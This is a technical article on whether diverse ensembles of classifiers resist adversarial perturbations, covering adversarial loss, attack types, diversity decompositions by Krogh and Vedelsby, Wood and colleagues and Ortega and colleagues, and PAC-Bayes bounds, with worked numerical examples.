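# Ensemble diversity and adversarial robustness: loss bounds and the trade-off between overfitting and underfitting

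## Adversarial perturbations, ensembles and the loss to be bounded

An ensemble combines the outputs of several machine-learning models into one prediction. Engineers build ensembles because different models tend to make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. Researchers have also proposed ensembles as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses so that a model gets it wrong. They hope that several sufficiently different models are harder to fool together than one model alone. Evaluating this defence takes some care because the literature uses several kinds of loss that are easy to confuse.

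### Perturbed inputs and adversarial loss

A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel a slightly altered copy that people can't tell from the original. According to an attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that linear spam filters have this weakness. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks by following the gradient of a function that measures the attack's success.

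Analyses of adversarial attacks usually let the attacker replace the clean input x with any input in a perturbation region, meaning all inputs within distance ε of x. If distance is measured in the max norm (ℓ∞), the attacker may change every pixel by at most ε. In the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the whole change may have length at most ε. Both norms are crude measures of whether two images look the same to a person.

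A loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Squared loss is (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the model's output and y the label. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class, and 0/1 loss is simply 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The adversarial loss at an input is the highest loss that the model has anywhere in the perturbation region. Averaged over the data, it becomes

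E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ].

The maximum stands inside the expectation, so the attacker gets to choose a fresh perturbation δ for every input.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the worst case has a closed form, which lecture notes from MIT derive for the max norm. The attacker raises the output most by moving each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which increases the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

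If f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1, the attacker can shift the output by up to 0.3 in either direction. At the input (1, 1) with label 1, the clean output is 1 and the squared loss is 0. The attacker moves the input to (1.1, 0.9), which raises the output to 1.3 and the loss to 0.09. At a second input, (1, 2) with label 0.2, the clean output is 0 and the loss is 0.04. Here the attacker increases the loss most by lowering the output to −0.3, which gives a loss of 0.25. The mean loss is 0.02 on the clean inputs and 0.17 under attack. The shift is modest because the model has only two weights. An image has thousands of pixels, and a tiny change in each can add up to a large change in the output.

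Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers search for perturbations that raise the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the perturbation region if the step has left it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, but granted that isolated worse points might exist. The loss found by a search is therefore only a lower bound on the true maximum, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

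Adversarial training uses the search for adversarial perturbations as a defence. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as finding the model parameters that minimise the expected adversarial loss. In practice, the trainer attacks the current model, updates its parameters on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels, and repeats the process. If the true adversarial loss is near zero, no allowed perturbation can fool the model.

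This protection has two drawbacks, according to NIST: generating attacks during training takes computation, and accuracy on clean inputs usually falls. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) cites a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues that quantifies the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness for one artificial data distribution with a parameter p of at least 0.5. On that distribution, a classifier that errs on at most a share a of clean inputs has an accuracy of at most a·p/(1 − p) under a strong enough attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Real data may not behave like this distribution, but the theorem shows that the conflict can come from the data rather than from a poor training method.

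### Combiners, ensemble loss and average member loss

An ensemble has members f₁ to f_m, and a rule called the combiner merges their outputs into a single predictor f̄. Members can differ because each was trained on a different sample of the data or started from different random weights. Common combiners for classifiers average the members' class probabilities, average their logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities), or let each member vote for a class.

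Averaging probabilities, averaging logits and taking a majority vote can give different results. If three members of an ensemble give a class the probabilities 0.99, 0.4 and 0.4 in a two-class problem, the mean probability is about 0.60. Averaging the logits gives about 0.78, because a logit grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, so a very confident member counts for more. A majority vote picks the other class, two to one. An attacker who can push a single member to extreme confidence can therefore shift the averaged logits a lot, but gains only one vote under majority voting.

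Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, choose the combiner for each loss so that the ensemble's output has the smallest average loss relative to the members' outputs. This gives the ordinary mean for squared loss, averaged logits for cross-entropy, and the majority vote for 0/1 loss. They need this pairing for their mathematics and do not claim that it predicts best. Averaged logits predict better than averaged probabilities in some conditions and worse in others.

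Two quantities now need separate names. The ensemble loss is the loss of the combined prediction, ℓ(f̄(x), y). The average member loss is the mean of the losses that the members have singly:

(1/m) · [ ℓ(f₁(x), y) + … + ℓ(f_m(x), y) ].

Suppose an ensemble takes the plain mean of the linear model above, f₁, and a second member, f₂(x) = −x₁ + 2x₂. At the perturbed input (1.1, 0.9), whose label is 1, the members output 1.3 and 0.7, so each has a loss of 0.09. The combined output is exactly 1, so the ensemble loss is 0, while the average member loss is 0.09. For squared loss with a plain mean, the gap between these two losses always equals the prediction diversity, which is the average squared difference between the members' outputs and the combined output.

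An ensemble whose loss is well below the average loss of its members may still not be worth building, because the members may be poor. The practical alternative is one good model trained alone, perhaps a larger one. Deng and Mu point out that most existing theory compares the ensemble with its own members, and that it is not straightforward to extend these results to a comparison with a separate single model.

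### Attackers who see the ensemble and attackers who do not

How much an ensemble helps depends heavily on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may still be able to send queries and read the answers. An adaptive attack is designed to take the defence into account. Against an ensemble, this means using knowledge of every member and the combiner to search for a perturbation that raises the loss of f̄, not just the loss of one member.

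An attacker without access to the target can attempt a transfer attack by obtaining or training a surrogate model, making a perturbation against it with white-box methods, and submitting the result to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, a tendency called transferability. An attacker may also use several surrogates at once, and diversity among them can help the attack. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* that this diversity keeps a perturbation from fitting the surrogates too closely to work on other models.

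In the example with two linear members, an attacker who has only f₁ as a surrogate moves (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9). This is the worst perturbation for f₁, but it leaves the ensemble loss at 0. An attacker who sees both members can work out that their mean is (x₁ + x₂)/2 and raise both coordinates instead, which increases the combined output to 1.1 and the ensemble loss to 0.01. That is still far below the loss of 0.09 for f₁ alone, so the ensemble is more robust here, but a test with only the transferred perturbation would have shown no weakness.

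Single networks show the same kind of gap. The 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. These figures are old and are included only to show the gap. Since then, researchers have repeatedly had to withdraw claims of robustness that were based on weak attacks. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences.

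### Training loss, expected loss and bounds

Training uses a sample because nobody can compute an expectation over all possible inputs. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, therefore define two adversarial losses. The empirical adversarial loss takes the worst loss in each example's perturbation region and averages it over the n training examples. The expected adversarial loss averages the same worst-case loss over the distribution the examples came from. Without an attacker, the two reduce to the ordinary training loss and expected loss.

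A model underfits when its training loss stays high, usually because the model is too simple or its training too constrained. It overfits when its training loss is low but its expected loss is much higher, because it has fitted chance patterns in the training sample. A model interpolates when it fits the training data so closely that its training loss is almost zero. Such a model does not necessarily overfit, since its expected loss may also be low.

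Adversarial attacks make both underfitting and overfitting harder to avoid. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean inputs, so a model that fits clean data well may underfit perturbed data. A larger model can fit the perturbed training data but still fail on perturbed test data, and this failure can get worse as adversarial training continues (robust overfitting).

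Theorists try to control the expected loss by proving an upper bound on it. A typical bound is the training loss plus a term that grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of training examples. It holds with high probability over the draw of the training data.

An upper bound on a loss can be far above the loss itself. A theorem that bounds an error rate by 1.3 is true but useless, since no error rate exceeds 1. Comparisons between bounds are weaker still, because the ensemble with the smaller upper bound can have the larger loss. Suppose a theorem bounds the expected loss of one ensemble by 0.9 and that of a more diverse ensemble by 0.6. The true losses could be 0.20 and 0.25, which satisfy both bounds even though the more diverse ensemble is worse. Subtracting a diversity term lowers the upper bound, but showing that the loss itself fell requires a matching lower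 bound or a measurement.

Some results in this literature are exact equalities, so they have no slack. Others approximate each model as linear near the input, as Guo and colleagues do when they analyse diversity under attack. This kind of approximation can be too high or too low, so it gives an upper bound only when combined with a bound on its error.

### Why diversity might help

The argument for diverse ensembles is that a perturbation that fools several different models at once is harder to find than one that fools a single model. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a version of this argument in terms of gradients. If the loss of every member rises in the same direction, the members share a larger set of perturbations that fool them, and making those directions differ should shrink that set.

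Several training methods build on this, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarises the main ones. GAL and TRS act on the members' loss gradients, ADP adds a regulariser based on the entropy of the predictions, and DVERGE uses its own diversity measure to reduce the members' shared weaknesses.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers majority votes among models that all fit the data about as well as the best one. If the models fail independently on a perturbed input, the chance that the majority fails falls exponentially with the number of models. For instance, if each model has a 30% chance of being wrong, a vote of three fails about 22% of the time and a vote of eleven about 8%.

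Voting increases the failure rate when each member fails more than half the time. If an attack fools each member 60% of the time, a vote of three fails about 65% of the time and a vote of eleven about 75%. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. It is plausible for a perturbation made against some other model, but an adaptive attacker undermines it by searching the whole perturbation region for the point where many members fail together. The same paper gives a version for members whose failures are correlated, but the defender does not know in advance how correlated they are under such a search.

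Researchers developed the mathematics of ensembles for unperturbed inputs, so one question is whether it still supports the intuition when an attacker picks the worst point in the region. Another is whether added diversity makes the individual members less accurate. Members that all fit the data perfectly cannot disagree on it, and a trainer who forces them to disagree may end up with members that fit it badly. Wood and colleagues argue on these grounds against simply maximising diversity for unperturbed data, because more diversity lowers the expected loss only if the members do not get worse.

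## How ensemble loss splits into average member loss and diversity

For squared loss, when the ensemble's prediction is the plain mean of its members' predictions, ensemble loss equals average member loss minus prediction diversity. This result goes back to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They proved it for ensembles of neural networks, but the proof works for any kind of member. The proof is short, and it shows why other losses need a different combiner and why classification error has no such identity.

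### The identity for squared loss

Fix one input with label y. Write f_i for the output of member i and f̄ for the mean of the outputs. A member's error is its distance from the ensemble plus the ensemble's distance from the label:

f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(f_i − y)² = (f_i − f̄)² + 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².

Now average over the members. The factor (f̄ − y) is the same for all of them, and the deviations f_i − f̄ average to zero because f̄ is the mean, so the middle term vanishes. Rearranging the rest gives

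(f̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σ (f_i − y)² − (1/m) Σ (f_i − f̄)²,

which is the ensemble loss on the left, then the average member loss minus the prediction diversity.

Suppose the label is 1 and two members output 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared-error losses are 0.01 and 0.25, so the average member loss is 0.13. The mean output is 0.7, and each member is 0.2 away from it, so the diversity is 0.2² = 0.04. By the identity, the ensemble loss is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, which matches the direct calculation (0.7 − 1)². But the first member's loss is only 0.01, so an ensemble can have a lower loss than the average member loss and still do much worse than its best member.

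The split also holds when members have unequal weights, as long as the weights are non-negative, sum to one and appear in every term. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined output in the example is 0.8, the weighted average loss is 0.07, the weighted diversity is 0.03 and the ensemble loss is 0.04. The split fails if an engineer uses 0.8 as the combined output but weights the two members equally when averaging the losses and the spread. The average loss is then 0.13 and the spread around 0.8 is 0.05, so the difference is 0.08, twice the true loss of 0.04. The middle term no longer cancels because 0.8 isn't the equally weighted mean.

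The diversity term doesn't depend on the label. If the label in the example were 0 instead of 1, the average member loss would be 0.53 and the ensemble loss 0.49, but the diversity would still be 0.04. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to estimate diversity from unlabelled data, which is usually easy to get. They also used it to choose which new examples to label. From 800 random inputs, they picked the one on which five networks disagreed most and added it to the training set with its correct value. On a simple one-dimensional function, the networks learned considerably better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

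The identity holds at every input, so it also holds on average over any set of inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that more diversity lowers the ensemble's expected loss if the members' own losses do not rise. They then tried to raise diversity by training five networks, each with a different subset of the 200 examples held out. They expected this to make the individual networks worse but hoped that the extra diversity would more than compensate. Holding out 40 examples per network gave the same ensemble error as holding out none. In other set-ups, holding out examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it, and they acknowledged that they could not say when it would help.

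### Other losses and the combiner they require

Wood and colleagues extend the identity to other losses. If ℓ(y, f) is the loss of prediction f when the label is y, their Proposition 3 reads

ℓ(y, f̄) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(y, f_i) − (1/m) Σ ℓ(f̄, f_i).

The diversity term on the right measures each member's loss against the combined output instead of the label. For squared loss, the decomposition is the identity above.

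The proposition has two conditions. First, the combiner must be the one that Wood and colleagues pair with the loss. Its output, which they call the centroid, is the value z with the smallest average of ℓ(z, f_i). Second, the loss must have a bias-variance decomposition. Without noise in the labels, this means that the expected loss of a randomly drawn model must equal the loss of the centroid plus the expected loss of the model measured against the centroid. Statisticians usually think of the random draw as training a model on a random sample, but Wood and colleagues point out that it can also mean picking one of the m finished members with equal probability. The expected loss is then the average member loss, the centroid is the ensemble's output, and rearranging the equation gives the proposition.

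For cross-entropy, the centroid is the normalised geometric mean of the members' probabilities. To calculate it, multiply the m probabilities that the members give to a class, take the m-th root, and divide by the sum Z of these roots over all classes so that the results add up to one. Averaging logits gives the same answer. Taking minus the logarithm of the combined probability of the true class gives

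ensemble loss = average member loss + ln Z.

A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so Z is at most 1 and the diversity, −ln Z, is never negative. Z is a sum over all classes, so the diversity doesn't depend on which class is the true one.

Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and class B the rest. The geometric means are about 0.671 for A and 0.224 for B, and dividing by their sum, 0.894, gives A a combined probability of 0.75. When A is the true class, the average member loss is 0.399 and the ensemble loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.288. When B is the true class, the average member loss is 1.498 and the ensemble loss is 1.386, so the gap is 0.112 in both cases.

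Many ensembles average probabilities instead of logits. Wood and colleagues show that the ensemble loss still can't exceed the average member loss, but the gap now depends on the label. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for the true class. In the example, the averaged probability of A is 0.7, and the gap is 0.043 if A is the true class and 0.294 if B is. Wood and colleagues don't call this gap diversity because it depends on more than the members' outputs.

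Squared loss and cross-entropy belong to a larger family, the Bregman divergences. Each comes from a strictly convex function φ through the formula

ℓ(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f),

where φ′ is the derivative of φ (its gradient, if the outputs are vectors). The choice φ(f) = f² gives squared loss. For the whole family, the centroid combiner converts each output f_i to φ′(f_i), averages the converted values and converts the average back. This is why the label drops out. In each member's loss, the label appears in the term φ(y), which is the same for the ensemble, and in a product with φ′(f_i). The combiner makes φ′(f̄) the mean of the φ′(f_i), so these products cancel when one subtracts the ensemble loss from the average member loss. Other members of the family lead to other combiners, such as the harmonic mean for the Itakura-Saito loss on positive numbers.

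Wood and colleagues left open which losses have a bias-variance decomposition of this kind. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considered continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when prediction and label coincide. Among these, only Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after an invertible change of variables have such a decomposition. Absolute error does not, so Proposition 3 cannot be applied to it.

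### Noise, bias, variance and diversity

The identity describes members that already exist. To see how the choice of training method affects an ensemble, Wood and colleagues average over everything random in training, such as the sample of data and the initial weights. Their Theorem 5 then states that

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the loss that even the best possible prediction would have, because the same input can come with different labels. A member's bias is the loss of its centroid over all possible training runs. For squared loss, the centroid is the member's average output. Variance measures how far a member's output typically falls from its centroid across training runs. Diversity is now the expected value of the diversity term in Proposition 3.

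Suppose that the correct output is always 1 and that, after training, each of two members outputs either 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each member's average output is 0.7, so the average bias is 0.09 and the average variance is 0.04. The diversity is zero when the members agree, which happens half of the time, and 0.04 when they differ, so its expected value is 0.02. The expected ensemble loss is therefore 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.11. If training could make the members always output different values, the diversity would be 0.04 and the loss would fall to 0.09.

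The loss cannot fall further in this example. When all members come from the same model family and training procedure, diversity can cancel at most the average variance, and the bias remains. Wood and colleagues measured this on California house prices. Their ensemble of 30 decision trees of unlimited depth had a mean squared error of 0.30, of which bias made up about 0.28, so diversity had cancelled almost all the variance.

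Different kinds of members can have biases in opposite directions, and then averaging cancels some of the bias too. For example, if the target is 1 and two members always output 1.3 and 0.7, each has a squared bias of 0.09, but their mean equals the target.

More diversity lowers this sum only when bias and variance stay fixed, so Wood and colleagues advise against simply maximising it. They trained ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units) and large networks (100 hidden units) on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The ensembles of small networks were clearly more diverse, but the ensembles of large networks had lower loss because their members had less bias and variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that changes that raise diversity often also alter bias and variance, so the loss could rise or fall.

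Adding more members of the same kind is the clearest exception, because it doesn't change the average bias or variance, so the whole improvement comes from diversity. When Wood and colleagues varied only the number of small networks in their MNIST ensembles, diversity correlated almost perfectly with how much lower the ensemble's classification error was than its average member's (r² of about 0.998). When they kept the number of decision trees at ten and varied their depth, r² fell to about 0.59. A study that reports a strong correlation between diversity and performance may therefore have varied only the size of its ensembles.

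An experiment with a different type of model shows how the terms can offset each other. In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, Veselý and Jitaru (2026) studied systems in which learned components called routers set each member's weight on each input. Both identities hold for any such weights, so the split still applies to each input. On two image and two tabular tasks, adding routers made the members more diverse but individually worse. The loss on held-out data still fell on three of the four tasks, though by about 10% at most.

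### Why classification error has no such split

Accuracy under attack, the usual measure of a defence, is one minus the average 0/1 loss. For this loss, Wood and colleagues prove (Theorem 10) that the gap between the average member loss and the ensemble loss must depend on the label, whatever the combiner.

Their proof is a single example. Suppose 60% of the members predict class 1, 40% predict class 2, and the combiner outputs class 1. If the true class is 1, the average member loss is 0.4 and the ensemble loss is 0, so combining the members lowers the loss by 0.4. If the true class is 2, the average member loss is 0.6 and the ensemble loss is 1, so combining them raises the loss by 0.4. The outputs are the same in both cases, so no formula based on the outputs alone can give the right gap between average member loss and ensemble loss in both. A combiner that outputs class 2 has the same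 problem, with gaps of −0.6 and 0.6.

Brown and Kuncheva showed in 2010 how disagreement affects the loss of a majority vote with two classes. If the majority is right, the ensemble loss is the average member loss minus the share of members that disagree with the majority. If the majority is wrong, that share is added instead. They called the two cases good and bad diversity. The vote overrules mistaken members in the first case and correct members in the second.

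One can still define diversity's effect as the gap between average member loss and ensemble loss, as Wood and colleagues do, and measure it on labelled data. This is useful for describing a trained ensemble, but the equation then holds by definition, so it can't predict how the ensemble will do. The gap can also be zero or negative.

### An upper bound that also covers voting

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, give up the equality and prove an upper bound. Their Theorem 1 covers three common pairings of loss and combiner:

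expected ensemble loss ≤ α · (expected average member loss − diversity).

The factor α is 1 for squared loss with averaged outputs and for cross-entropy with averaged probabilities. It is 4 for 0/1 loss with a majority vote. Each pairing has its own measure of diversity, which one calculates at each input and then averages over the data distribution:

- For squared loss, it is the variance of the members' outputs. The bound is then an equality, the one that Krogh and Vedelsby proved.
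- For cross-entropy, it is the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the true class, divided by twice the square of the largest of these probabilities.
- For 0/1 loss, it is the variance across members of an indicator that is 1 if a member is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a fraction e of the members is wrong, this variance is e(1 − e).

Ortega and colleagues also prove a version that uses the training data.

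The cross-entropy bound relies on the curvature of −ln p, which is 1/p². Because of this curvature, the average of −ln p over several probabilities is larger than −ln of their average, and the gap grows with the curvature and with the variance of the probabilities. The curvature is smallest at the largest probability, so using that value everywhere gives a lower bound on the gap.

For the two members that give class A the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the different versions compare as follows.

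| | True class A | True class B |
|---|---|---|
| Average member loss | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Ensemble loss, averaged logits | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Diversity by Wood and colleagues (exact gap for averaged logits) | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Ensemble loss, averaged probabilities | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Exact gap for averaged probabilities | 0.043 | 0.294 |
| Diversity by Ortega and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| Their tighter version | 0.034 | 0.156 |

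The diversity measure by Wood and colleagues is exact and doesn't require labels, but it only works for averaged logits. The measure by Ortega and colleagues applies to averaged probabilities. It requires the label and understates the benefit of combining the members, in this example by a lot when the true class is B. Their tighter version replaces the fixed curvature with a more complicated expression and understates the benefit less. The two measures aren't interchangeable, so a paper that reports the diversity of a classifier ensemble should state which one it used.

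### How loose the factor of 4 is

If a majority vote is wrong, at least half of the members must be wrong, so e is at least 1/2 and 4e² is at least 1. If the vote is right, its 0/1 loss is 0, and 4e² is never negative. So 4e² is always at least as large as the vote's loss, and averaging over inputs shows that the vote's error rate is at most 4E[e²]. This is the bound in Theorem 1, because the average member loss is E[e], the diversity is E[e] − E[e²], and subtracting the diversity from the average member loss leaves E[e²]. The argument holds for two or more classes.

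Suppose two ensembles for a two-class problem each have members that are wrong 30% of the time on average. In the first, exactly 30% of the members are wrong on every input. The majority vote is therefore always right, but the bound on its error rate is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, which is higher than the members' average error rate of 0.30. In the second, all members are wrong on the same 30% of the inputs and right on the rest, so the vote is also wrong on 30% of the inputs. The bound is then 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

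The bound ranks these two ensembles correctly, but it can rank others in the wrong order. If 45% of an ensemble's members are wrong on each input, the vote never errs and the bound is 0.81. If all members of another ensemble fail together on 10% of the inputs, the vote errs on 10% and the bound is 0.4. Choosing the ensemble with the smaller bound would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

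The theorem guarantees that a vote beats its average member only if the diversity exceeds three quarters of the average member loss. Ortega and colleagues derive a similar condition for beating a separate single model: the diversity must exceed the average member loss minus 1/α times the single model's loss. For a single model with an error rate of 0.20 and the ensemble above in which 30% of the members are always wrong, the diversity would have to exceed 0.30 − 0.20/4 = 0.25. It is only 0.21, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the vote beats the single model, even though the vote makes no errors.

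However, the factor of two can't be lowered in general. Suppose that slightly more than half of the members are wrong on 30% of the inputs, and no member is wrong on the rest. The vote is then wrong on 30% of the inputs, while the members' average error rate is just above 15%, so the bound is just above 30%. A smaller factor would require an assumption that rules out such splits.

Ortega and colleagues tested the bounds on ensembles of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. The tighter version of the cross-entropy bound was fairly close to the measured loss. They describe the bound for votes as "quite loose" and mention that another family, the C-bounds, is tighter. More diverse ensembles had a larger gap between average member loss and ensemble loss. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that diverse ensembles are better, since a large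 gap can also come from poor members, as with the small networks on MNIST.

### The limit on diversity

The members' own errors limit how diverse they can be. Lemma 2 of Ortega and colleagues states that

0 ≤ diversity ≤ average member loss

for all three of their measures. The lower limit holds because a variance is never negative, and identical members reach it. The upper limit follows from Theorem 1, since a negative difference between average member loss and diversity would force the ensemble loss below zero. The diversity measure that Wood and colleagues use for cross-entropy obeys the same limits, because cross-entropy can't be negative either.

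For squared loss, diversity equals the average member loss exactly when the ensemble makes no error. This happens, for example, when two members output 1.3 and 0.7 for a label of 1. If both members output 0.7 instead, the average member loss is the same, but the diversity is zero.

Krogh and Vedelsby had already noted that, for squared loss, diversity cannot exceed the average member loss, which is why they requested labels for the inputs on which their networks disagreed most. When members disagree strongly on an input, their average loss there must be high, but it can also be high when they agree, because they may all be making the same mistake. The limit also applies to training data, so members that fit that data perfectly cannot disagree on it.

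## What the bound says about unseen data and perturbed data

Theorem 1 of Ortega and colleagues bounds the expected ensemble loss using the members' expected loss and expected diversity, which nobody can compute. Their Theorem 6 replaces both with values from the n training examples and adds a term for the error this can introduce. The result is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected loss of a weighted set of models and holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. With probability at least 1 − η,

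expected ensemble loss ≤ α · [ average training loss of the members − training diversity + (2KL(Q‖P) + C)/(λn) ].

The factor α is again 1 for squared loss and cross-entropy and 4 for majority votes.

### The complexity term

Q is the set of weights on the ensemble's members. The prior P assigns weights to all the models that training could produce, and the analyst must choose it without looking at the training data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q differs from P, as the average of ln(Q/P) over the members, weighted by Q. If P gives 1,000 candidate models equal weight and the ensemble gives four of them a quarter each, the divergence is ln(0.25/0.001), or about 5.5. A prior that favoured those four would give a smaller divergence and a tighter bound.

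The bound holds for all Q simultaneously, so a trainer can, after seeing the data, choose the weights that minimize the right-hand side.

The bound counts the divergence twice because diversity compares pairs of members. If a share e of the members is wrong on an input, two members drawn independently according to Q, with repeats allowed, are both wrong with probability e². For 0/1 loss, this equals the average member loss minus the diversity. The other two losses have similar pair versions. Ortega and colleagues apply an existing PAC-Bayes theorem to the pair as if it were a single model. The divergence for two independent draws is the sum of the divergences for each, so the bound contains 2KL.

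C does not depend on Q. It reflects how far the training loss of a pair drawn from the prior tends to stray from its expected loss, and it includes ln(1/η). Its exact value depends on the unknown data distribution. For 0/1 loss, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that C is at most λ²n/8 + ln(1/η), so the whole complexity term is at most

(2KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/η))/(λn) + λ/8.

The analyst chooses the positive number λ to balance the two parts. In the example with 1,000 candidates, if n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the term is about 0.14 for λ = 0.01, 0.027 for λ = 0.1 and 0.13 for λ = 1. The analyst has to fix λ before seeing the data, because the theorem guarantees the bound for each λ separately. For unbounded losses such as cross-entropy, C has no such simple limit and can be large.

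The bound is looser for real networks than for 1,000 candidates, because the prior must spread its weight over every parameter setting that training might reach. A network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^320,000 possible settings. If the prior treats them all equally, the divergence is about 222,000. With 50,000 training examples, the complexity term is then about 2.1 even for the best λ, and α multiplies it by 4, so the bound is useless for an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. A prior that favours small parameters, or one learned from separate data, can give a much tighter bound.

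### Training ensembles to minimise the bound

Ortega and colleagues also used the bound as a training objective. They trained the four members of an ensemble jointly to minimise the bound, which rewards diversity, and compared it with an ensemble of four networks trained independently from different random weights. They ran the comparison with a network of 50 hidden units that predicts wine quality, and with two image classifiers, LeNet5 and ResNet20, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. LeNet5 is too simple to fit these images closely, while ResNet20 fits them almost exactly.

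Joint training raised diversity and lowered test error for the wine network and LeNet5. For ResNet20, it hardly raised diversity, and the ensembles performed about the same as independently trained ones or worse.

Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the limit on diversity, which can't exceed the members' average loss. If the average training loss is 0.01, the diversity term can subtract at most 0.01, however much the members disagree on new images. Joint training then gains almost nothing by making them more diverse.

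The independently trained ResNet20 ensembles still performed well. Networks trained from different random starts learn different functions, so they can agree on the training images and disagree on others. The bound in Theorem 6 does not include this disagreement, because its diversity term is computed on the training data. When training loss and training diversity are both near zero, only the complexity term is left.

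Going from two members to five improved the wine and ResNet20 ensembles but made the LeNet5 ensembles worse, and Ortega and colleagues have no convincing explanation for this. They also checked how often diversity was high enough for the theory to guarantee that an independently trained ensemble beats its best member. All the image ensembles with averaged probabilities met this condition. None of the majority votes did, although every one of them beat its best member, so the factor of 4 in the bound made the guarantee useless for them. The wine ensembles had so little diversity that they often lost to their best member.

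These experiments test the bound as a training objective, which is easier than using it to certify low loss. To compute the objective, Ortega and colleagues replace each ensemble member with a very narrow bell curve around its parameters. The divergence then contains a constant that grows as the curve narrows. This constant can be ignored during optimisation but must be included when certifying low loss. The experiments also used only unperturbed test data.

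### The inequality proposed for defences

Yao and colleagues mainly study attacks, but a short discussion in their appendix applies the theory to defence. They write that, within the perturbation region, "Expected loss ≤ Empirical ensemble loss − Diversity", and argue from this that a defender must balance a close fit against diversity. They cite Theorem 1 of Ortega and colleagues and Proposition 3 of Wood and colleagues, but neither result supports the inequality as written.

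Both theorems subtract diversity from the average member loss. If "ensemble loss" is read literally as the loss of the combined prediction, and its training and expected values are equal, the inequality requires that loss to be no greater than itself minus the diversity, which is false whenever the diversity is positive. In the earlier example with label 1 and outputs 0.9 and 0.5, the ensemble loss is 0.09 and the diversity is 0.04, so the inequality would require 0.09 ≤ 0.05. If the first term is instead the average member loss of 0.13, both sides are 0.09. Yao and colleagues may well have meant the average member loss, because they earlier define "empirical risk" as the mean of the individual models' losses.

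The inequality also lacks a complexity term. If all members fit the perturbed training examples perfectly, their training loss and training diversity are zero, so the inequality would rule out any error on new inputs. The two theorems that Yao and colleagues cite can't justify this step from training data to unseen data because neither covers it.

For majority votes, α is also missing. In the earlier example, where slightly more than half of the members are wrong on 30% of the inputs, the average member loss minus the diversity is only about 0.075, a quarter of the vote's error rate.

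With these corrections, the inequality becomes Theorem 6 on perturbed data:

expected ensemble loss on perturbed inputs ≤ α · [ average member loss on perturbed training inputs − diversity on the same inputs + (2KL(Q‖P) + C)/(λn) ].

### Which perturbations the corrected bound covers

The proof of Theorem 6 requires the training examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution used to measure the expected loss. Perturbed examples meet this condition if a fixed procedure makes each one from its own clean example, possibly with fresh random noise. The procedure could blur the image or attack a surrogate model trained earlier on other data. The bound then covers new inputs perturbed by the same procedure. If the surrogate was trained on the same n examples, each perturbation depends on all of them, so the perturbed examples are no longer independent.

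An adaptive attacker chooses the perturbation after looking at the ensemble, so each choice of Q has its own distribution of perturbed inputs. If a single Q is fixed before anyone sees the data, the attack is a fixed procedure and the bound holds. But a trainer picks Q after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all Q at once. Ortega and colleagues prove this by comparing the average loss of pairs drawn from Q with that of pairs drawn from the prior. If the perturbation changes with Q, the loss of each pair changes too, and the comparison no longer works without modification.

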